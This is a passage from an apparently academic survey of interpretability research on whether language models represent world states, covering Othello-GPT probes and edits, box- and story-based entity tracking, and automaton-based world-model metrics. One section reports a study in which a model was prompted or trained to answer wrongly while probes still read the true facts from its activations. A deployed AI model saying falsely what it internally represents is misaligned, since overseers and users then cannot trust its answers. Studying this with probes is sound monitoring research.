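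In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. (Belinda Li led the beaker study.) The network received each game as a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. Its input did not show the board, the colours, the rules or which squares were neighbours, so it had only what Bender and Koller call form to learn from.

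After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained the network again, its error rate was 0.02% on games it could not have seen, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, and 26% when applied to an untrained network. A linear probe always misclassified at least 20%, so the board seemed to be encoded nonlinearly.

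To edit the board, they used the probe in reverse. Training a probe adjusts its weights until its prediction matches the true board. Here the weights stayed fixed while the activations x moved, step by step, towards values from which the probe would read a chosen board B′:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's prediction, L is its error and α sets the size of each step. B′ differed from the real board by one disc. An edit at a single layer didn't last: in an example they show, the probe read the original colour again one layer later, presumably because the network had recomputed it from the moves. They therefore repeated the edit at five successive layers.

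The edited network's predictions should match the legal moves on B′. If B′ has N legal moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. On 1,000 positions, the average error fell from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 where the chosen board could not arise in any legal game, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Both lists contain N moves, so every wrong inclusion comes with one omission, and a position with any error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore implies that the network listed exactly the right moves in at least 94% of positions, and an average of 0.06 implies at least 97%. The objection that the edits push directly on the output mostly doesn't apply, because they changed a disc on one square and produced the right set of moves on other squares. The results on unreachable boards are evidence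 against the idea that the probe alone works out the position from the sequence of moves, because no legal sequence leads to those boards.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The encoding had appeared nonlinear because of how the researchers labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to as much as 99.6% with "mine" and "yours".

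The reason is the same one that made the linear probe fail in the earlier example of a door that may have moved. A disc's colour depends on the combination of whether it belongs to the mover and whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't capture. A network that predicts legal moves only needs to distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's, not black from white, because the same rule applies to both players.

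With a linear encoding, an edit is a single addition. For a given square, let p_d be the probe's direction for the label d, which is "mine", "yours" or "empty". The edit at each layer is

x′ = x + α · p_d.

The table compares this edit with the earlier method.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Earlier method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
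| Change a disc's owner, second half of the game | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |

The network also encodes which discs the latest move captured. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one captured disc, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information also affects the network's moves.

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions contained all the right moves. From about move 30, the predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the board. Simpler cues may be enough at that stage, because few squares are empty and most of those are playable. Yet the edits still worked, and the researchers conclude that the network uses the board there as well, perhaps to refine an early guess. The edits alone show that the board can control late moves, but not how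 much it ordinarily contributes to them.

### Where the board is readable but edits fail

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of several sizes and edited one layer at a time. They compared the network's output after an edit with its output on a game that led to the chosen board. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the moves, although a linear probe was about 99.5% accurate there.

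The board in those layers is probably left over from an earlier stage. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, so information stays in the total after the model has used it. By the last layers, the model has mostly finished computing moves from the board, so an edit there comes too late. A probe applied to those layers would still read the board accurately, even though the model no longer uses it.

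Hazineh and colleagues also found a linear encoding of the board in a one-layer network that played legal moves about 95% of the time. Editing the encoding didn't change the network's moves, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't use the board. That may be right, but if they edited the layer's output, there was no later layer to work out new moves, and the network could still have used the board within the layer. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the large one did.

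### A board made of local rules

Showing that Othello-GPT uses a board does not explain how it computes one. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, argues that the network combines many independent rules, each tied to particular squares, whereas a person would picture the board and update it after every move with a single rule for captures. One of the network's rules is that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result, so the encoded board fluctuates from layer to layer before it settles.

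The researchers found similar rules for deriving moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. For 75% of these patterns, they found a neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) in the middle-to-late layers that reliably activated when the pattern, or another pattern permitting the same move, was present. Other neurons responded to how many moves had been played, which is useful because corners and edges seldom become playable early.

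In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from a few yes-or-no facts about the board. In one late layer, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons' activations with their trees' predictions kept the network's accuracy high, while deleting the neurons reduced it sharply.

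In a finer, controlled test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that made a move legal for each of the 60 playable squares, such as one along a diagonal and another along a row. They switched off the neurons for the diagonal and compared positions where only the diagonal made the move legal with positions where only the row did. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the diagonal cases and 8% of the row cases. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the description of local rules.

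In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 3–6%. Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, and found cosine similarities of 73–97% after mapping. They regard this similarity as stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes and edits.

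Similar activations across models seem to be weaker evidence that the models represent the board. Models with the same inputs and task could have similar activations for other reasons, especially in the final layer, where Yuan and Søgaard compared them and where the activations must encode the predicted moves. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games each. The paper reports that those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27–38% of the time, so they did not share an accurate grasp of which moves the board allows. The study does show that learning to play legally doesn't depend on one network design.

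Whether a board representation built from local rules counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the decoded board applies to only one game and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. But Freeborn credits the network with an internal model of both the board and the rules, and his conditions for such a model don't require it to be compact.

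The definition used here covers the states of an environment and how they change. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents states is strong, since editing its encoded board changes its moves in the right way. It represents change piecemeal, with separate rules for captures in different places. A transformer of this size may not be able to do more. To update a finished board after each move, as a person does, it would need about as many layers as there are moves, and it has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. A comment on the 2024 report adds that the model completes earlier boards at too late a layer to use them in computing the current one.

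Local rules, unlike a single capture rule, predict that the remaining errors will cluster in unusual positions where the rules conflict or none applies. Another way to look for such gaps is to test whether the model treats the same board the same way when different move orders lead to it.

### Edits that create their own effects

Adding a direction at every layer can produce activations that never occur in ordinary games, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. In Othello, this is a more plausible explanation for failed edits than for successful ones. A network pushed outside its usual range would probably make worse predictions, but the edited network listed the legal moves for a different board almost without error. Copying activations from a real run, as in the beaker swap, ensures that each copied activation is one the network actually produces,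 though the combination can still be one that no input would produce.

The usual control for disruption is a random edit of the same size. Activations in Othello-GPT are lists of 512 numbers, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04, with any given direction. A random edit therefore changes the activations by the same amount but moves the encoding of a particular square only about 4% as far. If it changed the answer as often as the real edit, the real edit's effect would show only that the network was easy to disturb. But this control can be too lenient, because a network may ignore most random directions. A stricter control is to edit an unrelated fact, such as the owner of a distant disc, by the same amount.

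Neither control rules out a dormant route, in which an edit changes the model's answer through an activation that is normally inactive. Suppose the model has three activations in the door example. The first is +1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. The second is always 0 unless someone edits it. The third also tracks the door, as +1 or −1, and the model outputs "open" if the third plus three times the second is above zero, and "closed" otherwise. A researcher who doesn't know this takes a story with an open door and changes the sum of the first two activations from +1 to −1, its value when the door is shut, by subtracting 1 from each. The second activation is now −1, so the total is 1 − 3 = −2 and the model outputs "closed". The edit appears to show that the model uses the first activation, but the answer changed only because the edit made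 the second one nonzero.

Deleting information helps detect such cases. In the example, fixing the first two numbers at their averages would leave every ordinary answer unchanged, which would show that the model doesn't need them. How the direction was chosen also matters. Searching for any edit that changes the output can find a dormant route, but a probe trained on ordinary runs is unlikely to, because a number that never varies can't help it predict. Nanda and colleagues' directions came from probes, and Singh and colleagues found that deleting neurons that respond to the board damages ordinary predictions. These results make a dormant route an unlikely explanation for Othello-GPT, at least before the late game.

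### Right in the activations, wrong in the words

A model that encodes a fact correctly and uses it in some circumstances can still give a wrong answer in others. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) looked for such cases in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, making six facts to recover.

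Finding "nurse" and "Greg" in the activations isn't enough, because the probe also has to determine that Greg, not Laura, is the nurse. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activations at a name or an attribute are roughly the sum of a part for its content and a part that links it to its partner. To find the linking part, Feng and colleagues did the following:

1. Average out the difference between the two people's links, so that the model can only guess who lives where.
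2. Nudge the activations for a name in one direction and those for a country in another.
3. Measure how much the nudges together raise the probability of the right answer.
4. Keep the directions that do this best.

Swapping two people's activations within only 50 of 5,120 dimensions made the model swap their countries, even in texts about three people, which the search for those dimensions had not used. Swapping within random sets of dimensions, whatever their size, could not switch the links between people and countries without also switching the content.

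A rival method, which searched directly for dimensions where a swap would work, succeeded for the first two people but not for the second and third. When the researchers used the dimensions it found to read who went with what, the overlap between decoded and true facts (facts in both sets divided by facts in either) was about 0.35. That is close to the 0.33 (3/9) expected from guessing between the two names, which would get three of six facts right. The similarity measure may have been wrong for those dimensions, but a dormant route would produce the same pattern. The researchers' own dimensions gave an overlap of 0.99 on simple texts, so they vary with the facts in ordinary runs and also control the answers.

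They then put "Always answer the opposite" before each text. The table gives the share of texts for which the model's answers got all six facts right, and the same share for the probe.

| Texts | Answers, ordinary | Answers, with the instruction | Probe, ordinary | Probe, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 7% | 97% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 4% | 55% | 55% |
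| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 6% | 26% | 24% |

The instruction made the answers far less accurate but barely changed the decoded facts. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth, while the probe's overlap was 0.68, down from 0.78 before the training. Both probe scores correspond to roughly five correct facts out of six.

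In these cases the model clearly encoded the facts correctly while its words were wrong, but the experimenters had asked or trained it to be wrong. It could hardly give the opposite of the right answer without first working out the right answer. The facts were also stated outright and never changed, so the probe had to find who was paired with what but didn't have to follow any events. The results don't show that when a model loses track of a beaker or a game, its activations still encode the correct state.

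Feng and colleagues infer that gender bias affects both how the model links facts and how it answers from them. In one of their examples, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. Asked for the CEO's gender, the model may say "male". The probe was less biased than the answers, but it also made more mistakes when the text went against the stereotype. An edit could help separate the two effects. If researchers corrected the link between the CEO and "female" in the activations, any bias that remained in the answer would have entered later.

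## Following a state through a series of changes

A model could answer questions about Feng and colleagues' texts by finding the right sentence. In many environments, however, files move or people leave rooms, and no single sentence describes the result. The model has to combine a starting description with later events, and missing one event can make its answer wrong.

Suppose there are three boxes, and three things happen to them.

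| Event | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | book, coin | apple, key | bell |
| Move the key from Box 2 to Box 1 | book, coin, key | apple | bell |
| Remove the apple from Box 2 | book, coin, key | nothing | bell |
| Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2 | coin, key | book | bell |

Nothing has happened to Box 3, so a model can copy its contents from the starting description. For Box 2, copying the last object put there gives "the book", which is right only because the box was empty beforehand. Neither method works for Box 1, which started with the book and the coin and last received the key, but now contains the coin and the key.

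Questions about where an object is are easier, because the last sentence that mentions each object here gives its final location. The last mention of the key puts it in Box 1, and the last mention of the book puts it in Box 2. A reader could even use this last-mention rule to list the contents of Box 1 without the two middle rows of the table, by finding the last mention of each object and keeping the objects that ended up there. The rule fails if an event doesn't name the objects it moves, as in "swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 3", or if two objects share a name.

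### The boxes task

After finding that the beaker probes had succeeded almost entirely on trivial cases, Kim and Schuster designed a new task with four requirements:

1. The right answers should not resemble common situations in ordinary text, such as eggs in a bowl.
2. No single word or phrase should settle the answer, as "drain" did for the beakers.
3. Any worked examples or training data should share few words with the test.
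4. A model should not be able to succeed by putting new words into the slots of an example it has seen.

Each scenario starts with seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. Twelve operations then put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. A program picks the objects and operations at random. To meet the third requirement, one version rewords everything, so that "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" becomes "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C". The model must list the contents of every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

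Kim and Schuster compared the models with a strong random baseline, which picks zero to three objects from those the text has mentioned in the same clause as the box. For Box 1 in the example above, it could pick from the book, the coin and the key, but not the bell.

They also scored boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents had not as separate groups, and broke down the results by how many operations had affected the box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) shows why this matters. Llama 7B answered 28.7% of the paper's questions correctly overall, but 97.9% when no operation had affected the box and 4.3% otherwise. Only about a quarter of the questions concerned untouched boxes, but they produced nearly all of the model's score, which could be mistaken for a weak ability to follow events.

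In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's starting contents. A version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed, and still got more than a quarter of them right after seven operations. It also beat the baseline when some operations moved "the contents" of a box without naming them, which makes the last-mention rule unreliable. In that test, though, its lead shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

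T5, a much smaller model, reached nearly perfect accuracy on the basic task after training on it. When trained on scenarios with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of longer scenarios right. When Kim and Schuster included operations that didn't name their objects in both training and test, almost all of T5's mistakes were on questions that depended on those operations.

### Does tracking require training on code?

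GPT-3.5 was trained on a lot of code, unlike GPT-3. Programs constantly give variables new values, so Kim and Schuster suspected that predicting code teaches a model to track those values. The 2024 study tested this by comparing open models with copies that had been trained further on code. On boxes affected by at least one operation, the code versions did clearly better for Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek with 7 billion. The gains were small for Llama 2 with 7 billion and Gemma with 8 billion. The best model, an instruction-following version of Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.9%. Further training on mathematics helped little. For example, it raised the score of a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 45.5% to 47.9%.

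The code models had also trained for longer, on an extra 500 billion tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek's model. The study didn't include models trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text instead. The mathematical training was a partial control, but it used much less data where Kim and colleagues report the amount. Their results are good evidence that long further training on code helps, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from the code rather than the extra training.

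### Tracking in stories

Tasks with numbered boxes resemble puzzles, so small models may fail because of the format even if they can follow events. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (August 2026), using short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket and notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object that stays where it was put to four objects in four places.

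In the explicit test, the model has to say where an object is. In the implicit test, it is given two continuations, one in which the character later picks the object up from where it is and one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. The model succeeds if it gives the first a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Forty-eight people took versions of both tests on the first four levels, choosing between the two continuations in the implicit one. They averaged 75.3% on the explicit test and 79.3% on the implicit test.

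On the implicit test, accuracy in the Pythia family of models rose from 53.5% for the smallest (70 million parameters) to 89.6% for the largest (12 billion), reaching human accuracy at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect on both tests at every level.

The comparison with people is imperfect because they had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, whereas a model can look back at every word. They got only 87% right on the explicit test at the simplest level, where one object goes into one container and stays there, so some of their errors were probably lapses of attention. Kim and Schuster report that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes task when they could reread the text. The human-level result for small models applies only to the implicit test. In another family, OLMo 2, the instruction-following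 model with 13 billion parameters scored 65.6% when it had to answer in words. That is below the human average, but the model's average included the fifth level, which people didn't face. The 32-billion version scored 93.5%.

Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the earlier need for large models and lots of code may reflect the artificial format of the boxes task. But the tasks differ in more than format. In the boxes task, the model has to say what is in a place, and the answer can be a list in which every item must be right. In the stories, it has to say where one object is, which the last-mention rule can answer. In all eleven example stories that they print for the explicit test, the last sentence that mentions the object names the right container. A model could therefore score 100% on stories like these without working out where anything was earlier.

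The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different tasks. The models of 2023 and 2024 often failed to list what a box contained after several changes, while much smaller models can find where a named object last went in a story. Asking "where is the book?" about the numbered boxes, or asking what is in Sophia's basket, would help show how much the format matters. The stories don't settle the question about code either, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code, as Drożdż and Heilbron point out.

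### Invented names and reversed answers

A model might also guess where an object is from what it has read elsewhere, for example that keys are often in drawers. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this by replacing the objects with invented words, such as "rint" for "ring", or with improbable things, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. This rules out guessing from familiar pairings of objects and places, but not the last-mention rule, which works regardless of what the objects are.

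*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a state-tracking test that also changes what the answers mean. This part of the doctoral thesis reproduces a 2023 study of ChatGPT, so the scores are dated, but the method is still useful. There are ten boxes with a key in each. At every step someone opens a box and takes its key, and the model has to fill in 20 statements, such as "OPENED(BOX-3) = True". In one condition, random strings replace the names, so the statement becomes something like "NvSWxzvJb(jqC-3) = True", and the instructions explain what the strings mean. In another, the instructions reverse the values, so "True" means that the box has not been opened. A model that relied on the usual meaning would get every statement wrong.

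The table gives the share of cases in which ChatGPT got all 20 statements right, depending on how many worked steps the prompt contained.

| Names and values | 2 worked steps | 3 worked steps | 5 worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 22% | 34% | 36% |
| Invented names | 19% | 22% | 52% |
| Ordinary names, values reversed | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Invented names, values reversed | 19% | 14% | 12% |

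Invented names made no consistent difference when the values had their usual meaning. With about 50 cases behind each figure, a gap of a few points means little. Once the values were reversed, ChatGPT did better with invented names every time. Yang suggests that invented names help a model set aside habits from its training, which makes sense if the model strongly associates the word "OPENED" with "True" for an open box. Even with the values reversed, ChatGPT got between 69% and 89% of the individual statements right, so it mostly followed the new rule.

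The scores in the table look low partly because a model has to get all 20 statements right. With ordinary names and five worked steps, ChatGPT got 95% of individual statements right. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 20 right 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, which matches its actual score. There was stronger evidence of trouble when Yang replaced the early steps with a description of the state they led to. With ordinary names and two worked steps, the score rose from 22% to 46%, so the number of events caused much of the difficulty. Each event was easy to follow because nobody ever shut a box or returned a key. A model could tell whether a box was open by checking whether any sentence said someone opened it, regardless of the order of events.

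### Gathering the answer when the question arrives

A model can answer correctly whether it updates its account of the boxes after each event or works out the answer at the end. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models, mainly Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, to find out which method they use. Their texts described Kim and Schuster's boxes and ended in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

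If the model tracks the contents of all the boxes as they change, a probe should be able to decode them from its activations. The researchers trained 100 probes, one for each object, to predict which of the seven boxes the object was in, if any. They trained another 100 to predict only whether the object was in the box that the question asked about. Both sets used the activations at the final "the". For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all boxes scored below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box scored nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). After the correction for chance used earlier for blind baselines, these scores become at most about 0.2 and about 0.8.

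A probe at the final "the" would miss any box contents that the model might store at the words about each box. Tang and colleagues also probed the words of each operation, but they could not read the updated contents of the affected boxes there. They then tested whether the model works through the operations layer by layer after reading the question. If so, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they found no such order. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from across the text at once, when it reads which box the question is about. All these probes were linear, so they could have missed a nonlinear encoding.

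Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by editing activations. Their texts describe three boxes, each with one object, and then swap the contents of two. The swap is described without naming the objects, so the last-mention rule doesn't help. They copied activations from one text into another with a different swap. If the model stored the new arrangement as soon as it read the swap, copying the activations at the end of that sentence should change its answers about all the boxes involved. This changed the answers about only one box, while copying the activations at the point where the model answers had a stronger effect on all of them.

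Oh and Demberg found that Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was right 89% of the time with only 38 of its 672 attention heads active, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% with random sets of 38 heads. Some of these 38 heads seem to pass on an object's position in the text. The researchers took a second text, whose answer stood in a different position, and applied only these heads' attention positions from it to the original text. The model shifted towards the object at that position in the original text, not towards the object from the second text. So the model seems to keep information about each object where it first read about it, and to use the swap to decide which position to attend to. Most of these experiments used a single swap, for which changing the position once is enough.

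### One tag for removal

Code Llama retrieves a box's contents in much the same way whether the objects were in the starting description or added later. Some attention heads match the box named in the question with earlier mentions of it and pass on the position of the object next to each mention. Other heads then copy the object.

A removed object is a harder case, because the text still mentions it next to its box and the model has to leave it out. Tang and colleagues found that a sentence removing an object made the model less likely to name it relative to the other objects, even when the question was about a different box. They then trained probes to classify each object as present in a box, absent or removed. The probes could detect that an object had been removed at the word for the object and at the number of the box.

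Erasing this signal at the word for the object made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it at the number of the box did not. So the model in effect tags the jar as removed, without recording which box it came from. This tag gives the right answer in Kim and Schuster's task because no object is ever in two boxes at once.

This explanation predicts mistakes that the original task could not reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three new situations and tested Code Llama and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on them. The first two columns show how often the model wrongly left the object out. The last two show how often erasing the tag at the most effective layer brought the object back in those cases.

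| Situation | Omitted, 13 billion | Omitted, 70 billion | Restored, 13 billion | Restored, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and only the one in Box 0 is removed | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1, then put into Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

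The second row is the best evidence. In the first, the instruction makes no sense as written, and a sensible reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. Nothing in the second row's text justifies leaving out the second pill, and erasing the tag usually restored it, so the tag must have caused most of these errors. The third row shows that Code Llama doesn't follow even the last-mention rule, which would put the peach in Box 0. Erasing the tag helped less here, and Tang and colleagues think that the model also has to put the two events in the right order. Llama 3.1 almost never made this mistake, so the 50% in its last column is based on about three texts. Its lower error rates in all three rows suggest that it relies less on the tag or has something else that corrects the tag's effect.

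### Models that compute every state

Transformers can track state better when a task cannot be solved any other way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow a row of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the new order after each one. The main experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

A transformer that applied one rearrangement per layer would need about 100 layers. A faster method is to combine rearrangements before applying them. If three cups start in the order ABC, and we swap the first two, then the last two, then repeat both swaps, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. Each pair of swaps moves the first cup to the end, and doing that twice also turns ABC into CAB. The effects of the two pairs can be worked out at the same time.

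If h(t, l) is what the model holds at position t in layer l, and a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the rearrangements, the method is

h(t, 0) = aₜ, and h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1),

where the dot means "followed by". Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements that a position covers, so seven layers are enough for 100, because 2⁷ = 128. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

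Some of their models showed the expected signs of it. Once a layer has combined the early rearrangements into a later position, the model no longer needs the activations at the early positions. When the researchers replaced these activations, the stretch that the model didn't need grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and so did the share of states that a probe could read.

Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The example has four swaps, so the cups can only be in the order ABC, BCA or CAB, three of the six possible orders. These models then seemed to find the right one with something like the associative algorithm. They were less accurate on long sequences, where they began to get the order wrong but could still tell odd from even. The researchers found no model that worked step by step. They note that the signs they looked for are necessary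 for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models behave differently because the boxes task names every object that moves, so a model has less need to update anything. Training may matter as much. Li and colleagues' models had to produce the new order after every rearrangement, so they could not leave the work until a question came, whereas Code Llama learned from ordinary text and code, where a model seldom has to give the contents of every box after every sentence. It is an open question whether models use anything like the associative algorithm when they read natural language.

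### Whether assembling a state on demand is tracking

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) distinguishes looking up earlier tokens from maintaining a state, which it describes as updating hidden variables step by step as the environment changes. If tracking means maintaining a state in this sense, Code Llama doesn't track the boxes. But this definition would also exclude the associative algorithm, which gives the right order after every rearrangement without going through the rearrangements one by one.

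A model tracks state, as defined here, if its words follow the state, regardless of when it does the work. A shopkeeper who keeps every receipt and adds them up only when asked can report the balance as accurately as one who updates a ledger after each sale. By this standard, Code Llama's problem is its faulty method, since removing a pill from one box can make it lose track of a pill in another.

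A correct method of assembling the state on demand would still have costs. Tang and colleagues point out that a model with an up-to-date account could report on any box at once, whereas one that assembles its answers has to search the text again for each question. And some states are hard to assemble from a search. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes to variables in a program into four levels:

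1. A variable gets a value once and keeps it (x = 4).
2. A later value replaces the earlier one (x = 4, then x = 2).
3. The new value depends on the old one (x = x + 5).
4. Variables exchange values (x and y swap).

The last-mention rule solves the second level because only the last value matters there, but at the third level every change affects the result. The benchmark builds the tests for all four levels from the same sequences, so the number of variables and the positions of the changes stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell to chance as the texts grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

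One would expect this pattern from models that are good at looking things up and poor at updating a state, but a model that updates its state almost perfectly could show it too. If it handled each change correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get through 1,000 changes without an error only 37% of the time. At the second level, most of those errors wouldn't matter, because later values would replace the wrong ones.

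## Consistency across different routes to the same state

If two doors end up shut after different series of events, a model that tracks their state should allow the same continuations for both. If one is open and the other shut, the model should allow at least one continuation for only the open door, such as someone walking straight through. An experimenter can check both requirements from the model's outputs and their probabilities, without reading its activations.

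### States as sets of possible futures

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned these requirements into measurements for environments that work like finite automata. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a list of moves, and a rule that determines which moves are allowed in each state and which state each one leads to. Keyon Vafa's example, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), is a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog can jump left, jump right or stay put, but it can't jump off either end. With five pads, the automaton has five states.

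Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, at the left. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to pad 2, so the same sequences of moves are possible after either. "Right, right" takes it to pad 3. All three moves are possible from both pad 2 and pad 3, so we can't distinguish the two pads by comparing their legal next moves. We can distinguish them by comparing sequences of two moves, because "left, left" is possible from pad 3 but not from pad 2.

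The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. A finite automaton can describe an environment if and only if the environment's histories fall into a finite number of groups, each made up of all the histories equivalent to one another. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so any two of its states differ in at least one possible continuation, although that continuation may be long.

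It follows that a model which always gets the exact set of legal next moves right has recovered the whole automaton, since any continuation is just a series of next moves. But a model that is almost always right about the next move may know nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of the game Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room. Now take a program that ignores the game and picks each column with probability 1/7. If a column holds up to 1,000 discs, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, so all seven columns have room on

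(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

of the possible boards. On those boards, every move the program could pick is legal.

A test has to check moves further ahead to expose the program. If column 1 has room for three more discs on one board and five on another, a fourth disc in that column is legal only on the second board. Most continuations won't reveal such a difference. For one pair of boards in the paper, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both, although a sequence of only four moves can distinguish the boards.

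### Compression and distinction

The metrics therefore concentrate on the continuations that separate two states. Let s₁ and s₂ be two histories that lead to the states q₁ and q₂. L(q) is the set of continuations that are possible from state q, and M(s) is the set that the model accepts after history s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 1%. B is the set of continuations that are possible from q₁ but become impossible from q₂ at their very last move, and B_M is the corresponding set for the model. Then

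precision = |B_M ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| ÷ |B_M|,

recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| ÷ |B|,

where the backslash means "but not in". These give three scores:

- *Compression precision* compares two histories that lead to the same state. No continuation should separate them, so a pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Distinction precision* compares histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.
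- *Distinction recall* is the share of the real distinctions that the model makes.

The program that picks columns at random has perfect compression because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a new situation would distinguish between different states but do poorly on compression.

The full sets are far too large to compute, so Vafa and colleagues tested compression by sampling 30 continuations from the model after one history and checking whether the model also accepted them after the other history. More samples could only reveal more disagreements, so the compression scores below are, if anything, too high.

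### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, which the researchers represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride became a text that gave the starting point, the destination and then a compass direction for every turn. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths under randomly simulated traffic, and random walks.

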